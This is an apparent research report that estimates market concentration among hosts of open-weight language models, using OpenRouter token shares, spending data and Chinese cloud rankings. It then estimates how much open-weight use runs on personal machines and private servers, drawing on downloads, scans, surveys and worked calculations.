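Among these five hosts, the four-firm share is 99% and the HHI is 0.55. Other hosts may also have served the model, which would lower both figures. If Wafer, TypeSafe, InferenceNet and Nebius, four of the largest other hosts that day, had served only this model, DeepSeek would still have had nearly half of the model's tokens, and the HHI would have been about 0.29. Smaller hosts could lower the HHI further, but probably not to near the 0.06 for the router as a whole.

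The lower a host's input price, the more tokens it handled. The same pattern didn't hold for the total price of a million tokens, including output, which was about $0.013 at DeepSeek and $0.011 at DeepInfra, because DeepInfra's output was much cheaper. The input price depends on how much repeated text a host can serve from its cache. Repeated text made up 98.6% of DeepSeek's input and 79% of Parasail's. Lower prices may attract more use, but more use may also lower prices, because a host that keeps receiving the same customer's requests has more chances to reuse earlier work. Data from five hosts on one day aren't enough to separate the two effects.

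A host can also look large for a while because it serves one popular model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 84% of DeepInfra's tokens and 81% of Novita's on OpenRouter. If users moved to a model that these hosts served less cheaply, the hosts' shares could shrink as fast as Tencent's did.

Some hosts of an older model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also handle very little of its traffic. OpenRouter shows endpoints with only 0.4% and 0.3% of the model's tokens. Users can switch to these hosts if their usual host goes down, but the token counts don't show how much extra traffic they could take.

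### Traffic that goes to hosts directly

The share of a host's traffic that passes through OpenRouter varies widely. Fireworks processed 50.3 billion tokens there on August 26, and it claims to process more than 40 trillion a day in total. If that claim is right, OpenRouter handled roughly one in 800 of its tokens. Together AI's 163.8 billion tokens on OpenRouter were about 1% of its claimed volume. DeepInfra relies on OpenRouter more. Maheshwari reports that it was processing close to five trillion tokens a week around May, and based on OpenRouter's list for that month, about a seventh of them came through OpenRouter.

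Measured concentration is much higher if the claims of Fireworks and Together AI are taken at face value and combined with the open-model tokens that every other host received through OpenRouter. Fireworks then has 63% of the total, the four-firm share is 88%, and the HHI is 0.44, against 0.07 on OpenRouter alone. This calculation overstates concentration because it includes direct traffic for those two hosts but not for the others. If the missing direct traffic came to 60 trillion tokens a day and was spread thinly among other companies, Fireworks' share would fall to about a third and the HHI to about 0.12. Nobody outside the hosts knows how large the missing traffic is. Lisk (2026) modelled demand for individual hosts on OpenRouter and also had to assume the size of the market beyond it.

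Fireworks' tokens also may not belong in the same market as the rest. The company says nearly all of them come from models specialised on customers' own data. A customer with such a model probably can't switch hosts by picking another one from a router's menu, as a user of standard DeepSeek can.

Spending records don't rely on hosts' own claims about token volume. Ramp's *Inside the rapidly growing, and surprisingly narrow, AI infrastructure market* (2026) uses payments by customers of Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software. It identified 25 companies that rent out GPUs, run models for customers or sell access to models. Ramp's customers spent $260 million on them in the last quarter of 2025, and another $430 million went to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

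Together AI and Fireworks each had about 10% of the combined $690 million, CoreWeave had 6% and Nebius had 5%. Their shares of the $260 million alone are about 27%, 27%, 16% and 13%. On that smaller total, the four-firm share is about 82% and the HHI is between 0.18 and 0.20, near the antitrust agencies' threshold for high concentration.

Those figures are for AI infrastructure, which is broader than open-weight hosting. CoreWeave and Nebius rent out raw machines, which customers may use for training or for work that involves no language model. Ramp also couldn't identify spending on GPUs at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the three largest clouds are missing. A few buyers can also change the result. CoreWeave's customers on Ramp spent an average of $1.7 million each, so its share came from only about two dozen of them. OpenRouter had 700 customers, the most of the 25 companies, but they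 spent about $6,000 each, and its share of the combined spending was less than 1%.

Ramp's data suggest that large buyers contract directly with a few suppliers, while small buyers use routers to spread their use across suppliers. This would fit the dispersed shares on OpenRouter, but Ramp's figures cover only one quarter, before the rapid growth of 2026.

The largest gap in the data is the open-weight volume of the big clouds' services (Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI). Demirer and colleagues cite a total of 100 trillion tokens for Azure AI Foundry in the second quarter of 2025, or about 1.1 trillion a day. OpenAI's closed models are among Foundry's main products, so the open-weight share could be small. Demirer and colleagues obtained Azure's usage records by customer and model, but only for a restricted set of models and a selected group of customers.

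On November 27, two Gemini models accounted for about 45% of the tokens that Vantage recorded for Google's Vertex on OpenRouter, so open-weight models could be anywhere from none to a little over half of Vertex's traffic there. Customers who go to a cloud directly may use a different mix of models. Maheshwari argues that clouds win customers whose data they already store, without having to offer the lowest price. If so, three clouds that barely appear in the shares above could host a good deal of large companies' open-weight use.

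### China

The market-research firm IDC estimates how many tokens Chinese customers use through public clouds. For the first half of 2025, it put the shares at 49% for Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, 27% for Alibaba Cloud and 17% for Baidu AI Cloud (Yicai Global, 2025). That leaves 7% for everyone else, so the four-firm share is between 93% and 100%. The HHI is about 0.34, of which Volcano Engine contributes 0.24.

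KrASIA's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* puts Volcano Engine's share at 49.5% for the whole of 2025, slightly above the first half, although rivals put more computing power and sales staff into the market. MaaS, or model as a service, means selling access to hosted models. China's market grew from 114 trillion tokens in 2024 to 1,944 trillion in 2025, according to Lizzie Li of IDC. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, SiliconFlow and China Mobile Cloud behind Volcano Engine, in that order. SiliconFlow is the only specialised host in the top five.

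KrASIA's article points out that developers could in theory leave by changing only a few lines of code. An earlier KrASIA article, *Who leads China's AI cloud race?*, suggests they stay because clouds sell model access together with databases, virtual machines and data-management tools, and customers who already use these tend to take the model from the same place. Price cuts also helped Volcano Engine, whose token volume rose more than fourfold after it cut the price of its main Doubao model by 99.3% in May 2024.

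IDC's shares are not shares of open-weight hosting alone, because they include closed models. Volcano Engine sells ByteDance's own models, and the main Doubao models are closed. Alibaba sells closed Qwen models alongside the open ones. A count of open-weight tokens alone would probably give Volcano Engine a smaller share and SiliconFlow a larger one, but IDC's published rankings do not separate the two kinds. The 23 hosts of DeepSeek-V3/R1 on AI Ping show that the open segment had plenty of sellers, but not whether most customers used the same few.

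A ranking by revenue puts Alibaba Cloud first instead. It had 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, ahead of Volcano Engine (14.8%), Huawei Cloud (13.1%) and Tencent Cloud (7%), according to figures from the research firm Omdia relayed in GMT8 Press' *International authoritative report* (2025). The four firms' combined share was 71%, and the HHI was between 0.17 and 0.19. Omdia's market was worth 22.3 billion yuan in that half-year, whereas Li puts revenue from public-cloud model services at 3.07 billion yuan for all of 2025. Most of Omdia's market must therefore be something other than access to hosted models, presumably in large part machine rental. IDC's shares are the better guide to who handles prompts, and Omdia's to who supplies AI computing more broadly. Customers who run models privately are a separate market, which CnTechPost describes as far more fragmented.

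IDC's top five includes no company that mainly sells its own open models, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. Either their APIs were too small to rank in 2025 or IDC leaves them out of the category. On OpenRouter, by contrast, nine Chinese developers' own services, including those of Xiaomi, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.AI, carried about 47% of the open-model tokens on August 26, 2026. ByteDance leads inside China, but the OpenRouter entry for its model group, Seed, had less than 0.1% of those tokens, so neither ranking can substitute for the other.

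### Mergers and new hosts

When two hosts with shares *a* and *b* merge and keep all their customers, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. If Novita and DeepInfra had merged on August 26, when they had 5.5% and 5.1% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, the index would have risen from 0.068 to about 0.073 and the four-firm share from 43% to 45%. It would take several such mergers to make the market on OpenRouter highly concentrated.

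The mergers so far have affected token shares less than that. Cloudflare bought Replicate, a marketplace for running models, in December 2025, according to Maheshwari. Replicate appeared on none of OpenRouter's lists in 2026, and Cloudflare had 0.3% of open-model tokens there in August, so the deal barely changed the shares above. CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, which makes tools for developing models, in 2025. OpenRouter still listed a host under the Weights & Biases name in May 2026, but by September it listed CoreWeave instead. MongoDB, a database company, bought Voyage AI for $220 million in February 2025. Voyage makes models that turn text into numbers for searching, a narrower business than general hosting.

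Groq designs chips and runs open models on them. Its deal with Nvidia, which Maheshwari puts at $17 billion, was a licence rather than a purchase. Groq was still processing tokens on OpenRouter in September 2026, so the number of hosts did not fall, but Groq now has a close tie to Nvidia, the largest chip supplier.

Maheshwari expects much more consolidation among independent hosts. In mid-2026 he guessed that within 18 months two or three of the leaders would survive at scale, three or four newer companies would break through, and the rest would close or sell to buyers who wanted their staff. It is too early to judge the forecast, but the number of providers on OpenRouter rose by 20 between May and September.

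New hosts can also grow quickly. Wafer processed 29 billion tokens on OpenRouter on August 26, 0.3% of the open-model total. On November 27 it processed 1.88 trillion, 65 times as many, and was the fourth-largest provider on OpenRouter overall, ahead of OpenAI.

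## How much runs on personal machines and private servers?

Every token count so far comes from a company that handles the traffic. Researchers have to infer use on laptops and firms' own servers from software installs, model downloads, internet scans and surveys. These sources show that millions of people have the software to run open-weight models themselves and that the models they install are mostly small. They also show that some large companies run open models at high volume. None of these sources measures tokens, and estimates based on any of them can be off by a large factor.

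### Ollama and LM Studio users

The best-known figures come from Ollama. In July 2026, the company claimed that 8.9 million developers used it each month, twice as many as in January, and that it was adding close to a million installs a week, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. The article doesn't explain how Ollama identifies a developer.

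Most Ollama installs do not add a user. Growth from about 4.5 million to 8.9 million developers in six months averages roughly 170,000 a week, a sixth of the weekly installs. The other installs must come from people who try the program and stop, users who set it up on another machine, or scripts that install it automatically. Tunguz, whose venture firm led Ollama's latest funding round, seems to confuse installs with developers when he writes that the number of developers is growing by nearly a million a week. At that rate, Ollama would have gone from no users to 8.9 million in about nine weeks.

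Some of those developers also use Ollama without running anything locally. If a model is too big for their laptop, they can use the same setup to run it on Ollama's own cloud, which bills for GPU time. Ollama handles those prompts itself, so it is a host with request-level reach. Its cloud offers GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and other large models, which developers probably use for their heaviest work. Ollama's count does not separate cloud users from local ones. Tunguz runs 70–80% of his own work on local open models, but he is an investor in the company and unlikely to be a typical user.

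Ollama also claims a presence in 85% of Fortune 500 companies, though one employee running it on a laptop could be enough for a company to be counted.

There is even less information about LM Studio. Its recruitment page mentions "millions of users around the world". Companies had to contact the developer for a commercial licence until July 2025, when LM Studio dropped the requirement (Willison, 2025, *LM Studio is free for use at work*). Since then, firms have been able to adopt the program without leaving any record with the developer.

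Even an exact count of users would not measure how much they use the models, because someone who asks a local model one question a month counts the same as someone who leaves a coding agent running all day.

### Downloads by model size

Model downloads are easier to check, because Hugging Face publishes them. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models there, excluding image generators and other models that don't produce text. They define a download as any request to the server that holds a model's files, whether by a person or a program. Hugging Face gave them monthly totals for six leading developers from November 2023 to July 10, 2025. Since then, their own software has recorded every public model's total each day.

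Lambert and Brand also tried to remove suspicious bursts of downloads. In the historical data, they filtered out days when a model's downloads fell far outside its usual range, with a threshold of 2.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). This catches a sudden spike, but not an automated job that downloads the same model every day. The data from August 2025 onwards have no such filter, so some of the recent growth may consist of bursts that the earlier method would have removed. Cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. They also put the total for their tracked models at over 3 billion, so the count is uncertain by about half, even before considering what a download means.

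The table gives the most downloaded model in each size class, and the tenth, by total downloads up to May 23, 2026.

| Parameters (billion) | Most downloaded model | Its downloads (million) | Tenth model's downloads (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 | 11.8 |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 | 39.4 |
| 7–9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 | 30.2 |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 | 15.5 |
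| 50–100 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 | 3.4 |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 | 3.5 |
| 250 and over | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | 3.8 |

Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters account for 33.8% of downloads, and all models under 10 billion for about 75%. Many laptops can run models of this size, but these shares are not clear evidence of heavy local use. Pythia-160m, a tiny model built for research, has 13.4 million downloads, more than the far more capable Llama-3.3-70B. Few people would choose to chat with Pythia-160m, so most of its downloads probably come from experiments and automated jobs.

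Small models also lead partly because there are more of them. Hugging Face (2026) used the ATOM data to compare typical top-ten models and found that those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion. In the May list, median downloads differ by 5 to 13 times, depending on the size classes compared. Both gaps are much smaller than the one in the table's first column of downloads.

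Download counts for all of Hugging Face are even less useful for this question. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters in 2025, and Hugging Face describes models of that size as tools for search, tagging and document processing. The mean rose from 827 million in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025 because a minority of users now download very large models. The 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of those on the site, account for 49.6% of downloads.

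To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of a strong competitor of the same size and age:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

The relative adoption metric (RAM) is *D* / *C*₁₀, where *D* is the number of downloads of model *m* in its first *t* days and *C*₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in its size class *b* had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, and the tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000, so its RAM is 4.8.

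OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a download-based score of 20.3 after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1, although DeepSeek's models had the largest share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. The gap is consistent with a few hosts serving DeepSeek's models to many customers while many organisations run gpt-oss-120b, which is too large for most laptops, on their own servers. But automated downloads could also have raised OpenAI's score, and download counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

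### One download, or a million

Software developers often use continuous integration, which means testing a program automatically whenever somebody changes it. Each test may run on a new machine that has to fetch everything it needs, including a model. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes this process for vLLM, a program that serves a model to many users at once. vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026. They run hundreds of rounds of tests a day, each with hundreds of jobs, and most jobs use small models that need only a fraction of a GPU.

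vLLM's developers download each model once per cluster of machines and keep it on shared storage, so their tests hardly affect download counts. If each test job downloaded its own copy, even 100 rounds of 100 jobs a day would add 300,000 downloads a month, mostly of small models. For comparison, 500,000 downloads in the first 30 days would put a model with 1 to 5 billion parameters among the top ten of its class. Another project could run the same tests without shared storage and generate thousands of times as many downloads as vLLM.

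Counts of the software itself have the same weakness. Luu reports more than 5.6 million monthly installs of vLLM through Python's package manager and 2.5 million monthly downloads of its container images. Automated systems install packages repeatedly, and both hosts and private firms can use vLLM. *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (Clyburn, 2026) recommends Ollama for simple deployments and vLLM for production servers. The vLLM count therefore roughly indicates server use and the Ollama count personal use, although some people run Ollama on servers too.

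Download counts can also understate use when one download serves a large application. Carey (2026) reports in *Mozilla Report* that the payments company Stripe moved to open models running on vLLM, where they handle 50 million calls a day, or about 1.5 billion a month. Once Stripe has copied the weights to its own storage, those calls need not add any downloads. Someone who downloads the same model and never runs it can add just as much to the total.

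Download counts also miss copies that people get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand mention ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, and the copies that clouds store for their customers. Their list of mainline releases probably also misses many versions repackaged by hobbyists. Hugging Face attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to independent or unaffiliated developers, many of whom quantise other people's models to fit on smaller machines. Laptop users are especially likely to want those versions, so counting only the original releases could understate local use, even though automated tests overstate it.

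Lambert and Brand argue that downloads correlate strongly with other usage data despite these problems. The correlation is clear for national shares, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in both downloads and OpenRouter traffic, but it is weaker for individual developers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of the open-model tokens in their OpenRouter data by January 2026, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Meta's share of those tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, while its Llama models remained second in total downloads. The OpenRouter data cover only the top ten models each month, so Llama models may still have had some use there.

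### Scanning for exposed machines

An internet scan can find running installations rather than copies of files. *Silent Brothers* describes the largest published scan for Ollama, which security researchers at SentinelLABS ran with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. By default, Ollama answers requests only from the machine it runs on. If someone changes one setting to accept requests from elsewhere and the network lets them through, a scanner can find the installation and retrieve a list of its models.

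Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries. (SentinelLABS calls these machines hosts, though most presumably don't sell access to anyone.) About 13% of the machines, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Another 36% appeared only once and accounted for less than 1%.

SentinelLABS describes the 23,000 persistent machines as generating most of the activity, but an observation means only that a machine was reachable during a scan. A machine seen in every scan may have done less work than one seen only once. However, about 5,000 capable machines were available 87% of the time and had an average of 1.8 models actively running, which looks like regular service.

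Estimates of where the machines are depend on how their networks are classified. When SentinelLABS groups networks by kind of infrastructure, 32% of machines are on the largest clouds and 32% on telecom or residential networks. When it uses each network's registered type instead, 56% are on fixed-line telecom networks, including home internet providers. About 16% of machines have no label under the first method and 19% have none under the second, so labeling them could change either split considerably.

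A cloud company can stop use on a machine it rents out by suspending the customer's account. A home computer has no hosting account to suspend, though the internet provider might be able to cut its connection. Machines on residential networks had more models installed on average, but a smaller proportion were running one when the scan reached them. Machines at small cloud companies were more persistently online and more often active. Counting machines therefore probably overstates the residential share of the work.

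The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of machines, with the ranges 1–3 billion and 4–7 billion close behind. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, machines or days. About 72% of the quantised formats it saw used 4 bits per parameter, which cuts the memory a model needs to about a quarter of the 16-bit version's. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by September–December. Many owners evidently keep several models, so a model's presence does not show how often they use it.

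The count of 175,108 machines is a minimum for the number of Ollama installations during the period, unless the scan counted some machines more than once. That could have happened if it identified machines by internet address, because a home computer's address can change. Such changes might also explain some of the machines seen only once.

Estimating the total from this floor of 175,108 exposed installations would require knowing what fraction of installations are exposed. The total would be 17.5 million if 1% are exposed and 1.75 million if 10% are. Ollama's figures are not enough to determine the fraction. Dividing 175,108 by the roughly 4.5 million developers of January 2026 gives about 4%, but the scan accumulated machines over 293 days, while Ollama counts monthly developers. Using only the 23,000 persistent machines gives 0.5%. Both calculations assume one installation per developer.

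Exposed machines are also unrepresentative of private installations. Home routers and company firewalls normally block incoming connections, so the scan can miss a laptop even if its owner changes Ollama's setting. It is much more likely to find a server that someone has set up for remote access. The scan is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary private installations are used, and it doesn't cover LM Studio, llama.cpp or vLLM.

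### What developers report

Surveys can cover people whose machines a scanner can't see. In May 2026, the developer survey company SlashData partnered with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of those using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. That works out to about 40% of all the developers surveyed having an open model in production and about 45% having a closed one.

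These results count hosted and self-hosted models together, so a developer who calls DeepSeek through Together AI and one who runs it on an office server both count as using an open model. In the published answers, developers most often complained about deployment and scaling, maintenance, and managing infrastructure and its costs. A hosted API takes over much of this work, so the complaints suggest that a good number of respondents tried to run models themselves. They don't show how many succeeded, or how many then moved to a host.

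Production use of open models barely rises with company size, from 53% at small businesses to 57% at large enterprises, while production use of closed models rises from 54% to 73%. SlashData concludes that money and in-house expertise are not the main obstacles, since large enterprises have more of both. Another explanation is that large companies already have contracts with cloud providers and closed-model developers, which would make closed models easier to put into production. The survey can't separate these explanations.

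SlashData's earlier *Progression of how developers engage with AI* found that 32% of professional developers were adding AI features to applications in the first quarter of 2026. Of these, 67% used open models and 51% used proprietary ones. About 21% of all professional developers were therefore building with open models. Both percentages in the May survey are much higher, more likely because the sample or question differed than because usage changed within a few months.

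Mozilla published the May results in its *State of Open Source AI* report. In its announcement, Mozilla claims open models account for roughly a third of "real-world AI usage" but only 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report for a 20% usage share. According to Carey, Mozilla used OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token dataset, and the two usage shares match the different results that Aubakirova and colleagues and Nagle and Yue got from that router. Neither share includes models run privately, so the report's headline number is not evidence about self-hosting.

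The SlashData surveys also count developers rather than how much they use the models. Stripe's 50 million daily calls might be represented by a handful of respondents, and a hobbyist's weekend project would be represented by one. No public survey seems to have asked both where each open model runs and how many tokens it processes.

### Do router data miss the small models?

Small models (those under 15 billion parameters) are losing share on OpenRouter, though Aubakirova and colleagues warned that people may be running them elsewhere. Mozilla.ai, a Mozilla company that makes developer tools, raises this as an objection in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. It calls it "highly probable" that small models are widely used for translation, summarisation and processing private data on machines where OpenRouter can't count their use. The article gives no figures to support this, and it promotes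 Mozilla.ai's own product for tracking local use.

Small models are common outside the routers. The three most common size ranges on exposed Ollama machines are all below 15 billion parameters, and about three quarters of the downloads in the ATOM data are of models under 10 billion. The difference from router use is even clearer for Llama, which had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten by August 2025 but was the most common model family on exposed machines in every count.

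It is much less clear that small models are holding their share of use. A downloaded model may sit unused, and an old Llama may remain on a server because nobody deleted it. To offset small models' declining share on OpenRouter, local use of them would have to grow about as fast as hosted use of larger ones. On OpenRouter, traffic outside the four big US laboratories' closed models grew about sixteenfold in the first half of 2026, while Ollama's monthly users only doubled. For Ollama's token volume to keep pace, the average user would have had to process about eight times as many tokens as before.

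That is possible, because agents use far more tokens than chats do. Ollama's chief executive, Jeff Morgan, told reporters that open models became good enough for agentic work such as coding around January 2026. But users could send that work to Ollama's cloud, where the larger models would suit it better than a small model on a laptop. Without token counts, the evidence supports Mozilla.ai's claim about the number of small models in use, but not about their share of the work.

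Mozilla.ai's tracking product can record requests that a program sends to a local server, even when the model runs entirely on a laptop. Published totals from it would help, but they would have the same selection problem as a router's data because they would cover only developers who chose to install it.

### Rented GPU servers

Rented servers are the easiest part of private use to investigate because the rental firm has customer and billing records. The most detailed account comes from Runpod, which rents out GPUs. *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026) describes an analysis of Runpod's infrastructure, which more than 500,000 developers and companies use. Qwen had overtaken Llama as the language model that customers most often deployed for themselves, and Llama 4 had almost no users. On the exposed Ollama machines, Llama still led. People who rent servers may update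 their models more often because they pay by the hour, or the difference may just reflect the earlier date of the Ollama scan.

Daniels gives no token volumes, and Runpod has an interest in presenting its customers as representative. Much of the customers' work involves images and videos rather than text, and they spend more effort on improving the resolution of existing videos than on generating new ones.

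For its analysis, Runpod classified which models its customers used, partly by running a language model over production logs. A rental firm can therefore sometimes identify the models on its machines, which goes beyond the minimum that Heim and colleagues describe. This doesn't mean that Runpod reads prompts or could refuse individual requests, but it might know which accounts to look at if it wanted to act against the use of a particular model.

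Runpod's size gives a rough sense of the scale. Stripe, its payment processor, puts Runpod's annual recurring revenue at more than $120 million, about an eighth of the level that Fireworks and Together AI have each passed. That revenue also includes training, images and video, but many other firms also rent out GPUs. In September 2026, 33% of the Ramp customers that paid any specialist GPU cloud used Runpod, up 11 percentage points in a year. This is a share of customers, not of spending, and companies may use several suppliers at once.

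The largest clouds also rent GPUs, but no public data separates the customers who run open-weight models on them from those who train models or do unrelated work. Large clouds host 32% of exposed Ollama machines, which shows that many customers run open-weight models there, but not how much they use them.

### Company data centres

Public evidence on companies' own data centres consists mostly of individual cases. Stripe is the best documented. Its number of calls is known, but Carey reports only that it uses a fleet of GPUs, not whether it owns them. Ownership determines whether Stripe's use is within account-level reach, and companies have little reason to publish that detail.

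Red Hat's *How vLLM accelerates AI inference* also cites LinkedIn's hiring assistant and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which both run on vLLM. Rufus reportedly served 250 million customers in 2025. Download counts would not reveal use on this scale. But vLLM can also serve a company's own unpublished models, so these cases show how much use private servers can handle, not necessarily how much of it involves open-weight models. Amazon also owns the cloud it would otherwise rent, so no outside host could refuse it service.

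Such companies may be exceptions. Constellation Research hypothesizes that enterprises will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a host can offer the same models without customers having to run GPUs. According to Carey, developers who gave up on open models most often blamed integration, maintenance and operational complexity. Carey also reports that projects with outside vendors reached production far more often than projects that companies built alone. Both findings fit the hypothesis, though an outside vendor may help a customer set up its own servers instead of selling it access to a hosted model.

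Companies with the largest workloads have the most to gain from running models themselves. Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% when it moved to open models on vLLM, using a third as many GPUs as before. A few companies like this could process more tokens than millions of Ollama users, so the total for private servers depends heavily on firms that don't publish their usage.

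## What share of open-weight use is out of the hosts' reach?

Personal machines process something like 1% of open-weight tokens, if most of their owners chat with small models and few run agents. The plausible range is well under 1% to nearly 20%. Companies' own and rented servers probably process several times as much as personal machines. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of either share, so the estimates below are original calculations from the few available inputs.

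The share of tokens on personal machines, leaving servers aside for the moment, is

share = *N* × *t* / (*N* × *t* + *H*)

where *N* is the number of machines active on a given day, *t* is the number of tokens each one processes that day, and *H* is the number of tokens that hosts process.

### Ten million machines

Ten million is a generous value for *N*. Ollama's 8.9 million developers are a monthly count, so fewer are active on any one day, though LM Studio adds an unknown number. Work on Ollama's cloud counts toward *H*. According to Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026), the cloud's token volume has more than doubled every month on average, while the number of users took six months to double. The heaviest work may therefore be moving to the cloud.

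This estimate uses 50,000 tokens a day for *t*. That is about eight average-sized OpenRouter requests (roughly 6,400 tokens each), which is plenty for someone who asks a chatbot questions.

This estimate uses 53 trillion tokens a day for *H*, the combined volume that Fireworks and Together AI claim. Most of that is Fireworks' volume, which was 15 trillion a day about a year earlier, according to Fireworks (2026). Dholakia, Feinstein and Bondy, whose firm invested in Fireworks, put its current volume at about 43 trillion, slightly above the company's own figure.

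Ten million personal machines at 50,000 tokens a day each make 0.5 trillion tokens a day, or 0.9% of the 53.5 trillion total. At that rate, it would take about 118 million machines to reach 10% of tokens and about 1.06 billion to reach half.

The 53 trillion also leaves out most hosts. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026), written with OpenRouter's head of insights, puts OpenRouter's traffic at 164 trillion tokens a week in late September, about 60% of it open-weight, or 14 trillion open-weight tokens a day. Fireworks and Together AI served very little of OpenRouter's traffic in August, so adding the 14 trillion double-counts little. It brings *H* to about 67 trillion and lowers the local share to 0.7%. Including the big clouds and the developers' own APIs would lower it further.

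### What if the machines run coding agents all day?

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding uses orders of magnitude more tokens than chat, and that input tokens make up most of the cost. An agent that resends a 20,000-token history 20 times in one task uses eight times the daily allowance above.

The best evidence on use per person is Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), which covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Counting cached tokens, the median developer used about 51 million tokens a month on AI coding (1.7 million a day over a 30-day month), and the developer at the 90th percentile used about 380 million (12.7 million a day). These developers worked for companies that track their AI use, and they presumably used mostly hosted models, so their usage may differ from that of someone running a small model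 on a laptop.

A laptop would take a little over an hour to process the median developer's daily load of tokens, and almost nine hours for the 90th-percentile load. This estimate assumes a small model that writes 30 tokens a second and reads 300 new ones a second. It also assumes that 94% of tokens are input, as on OpenRouter, and that the laptop can reuse earlier work for 86.4% of that input. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) report the 86.4% figure in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, based on measurements from their company's own servers. Under these assumptions, a million tokens take about 42 minutes, most of it spent writing, and a laptop running around the clock could process at most about 34 million tokens a day. Real coding requests contain proportionally more input than the OpenRouter average, so the true times could be shorter.

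Speed therefore doesn't rule out heavy local use. If each of the ten million machines processed as many tokens as the median developer in Jellyfish's data uses, together they would process 17 trillion a day, or 24% of the total. A 10% share would take 3.5 million such machines, and half would take 31 million.

Not every local user probably works this way, so the high case assumes that one machine in ten runs agents for eight hours every day and the rest process 50,000 tokens a day each. The million busy machines would process 11.5 million tokens a day each, and all ten million machines together about 12 trillion, which is 18% of the total. Even this looks too high, because eight hours every day is 56 hours a week, and Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the million machines ran for 20 hours a week instead, the local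 share would be about 8%. The models that do agent work best are also too large for most personal machines, which gives people a good reason to send that work to a host.

### Rented and company-owned servers

Private servers need a separate estimate, which can start from Stripe's 50 million calls a day. If each call used 6,400 tokens, the OpenRouter average, Stripe alone would process 0.32 trillion tokens a day, nearly two thirds of what ten million laptops process in the worked case. If its calls were shorter, at 1,000 tokens each, it would process 0.05 trillion.

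Nobody knows how many companies resemble Stripe, but ten of them would process between 0.5 and 3.2 trillion tokens a day. We can also roughly estimate use through rental firms from Runpod, whose revenue is about an eighth of Fireworks'. If Runpod's customers got as many tokens per dollar as Fireworks' customers do, they would process about 5 trillion a day. That is too high for Runpod, because its customers also train models and make images and videos, but it leaves out every other rental firm. Adding the 5 trillion to the upper figure for ten companies like Stripe gives a high case of about 8 trillion tokens a day.

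| Where the model runs | Low (trillion tokens a day) | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 53 (99%) | 53 (93%) | 53 (73%) |
| Rented and company-owned servers | 0.5 (0.9%) | 3.2 (6%) | 8 (11%) |
| Personal machines | 0.03 (0.1%) | 0.5 (0.9%) | 12 (16%) |

The low case for personal machines assumes three million machines at 10,000 tokens a day each. All three columns use 53 trillion for the hosts' volume, which is too low, so they overstate the other two shares somewhat.

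Only the company-owned part of the server row is out of reach, and the available data can't separate it from the rented part.

Whether companies move more work to their own servers depends partly on how busy they can keep those servers. Peng and colleagues at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron compared one developer's use of Claude through an API with the same developer's use of GLM on the company's servers, over 28 days each. GLM cost 40.1% less overall when other teams shared the GPUs, but 43.8% more when the company reserved them for this work. A host can spread its machines over many customers, which most companies cannot do. The study covers one person and didn't randomise the order of the two periods, and the developer had to repair far more of the code written with GLM.

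### The most uncertain input

When the local share is small, doubling the number of machines or the tokens per machine roughly doubles it, and so does halving the hosts' volume. Some inputs have wider plausible ranges than others. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the worked case.

| Input | Range tried | Local share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per machine per day | 10,000 to 1.7 million | 0.2% to 24% |
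| Active machines | 3 million to 20 million | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| Hosted tokens per day | 370 trillion to 53 trillion | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| Cached tokens in the hosts' totals | Include all, or remove 88% | 0.9% to 7% |

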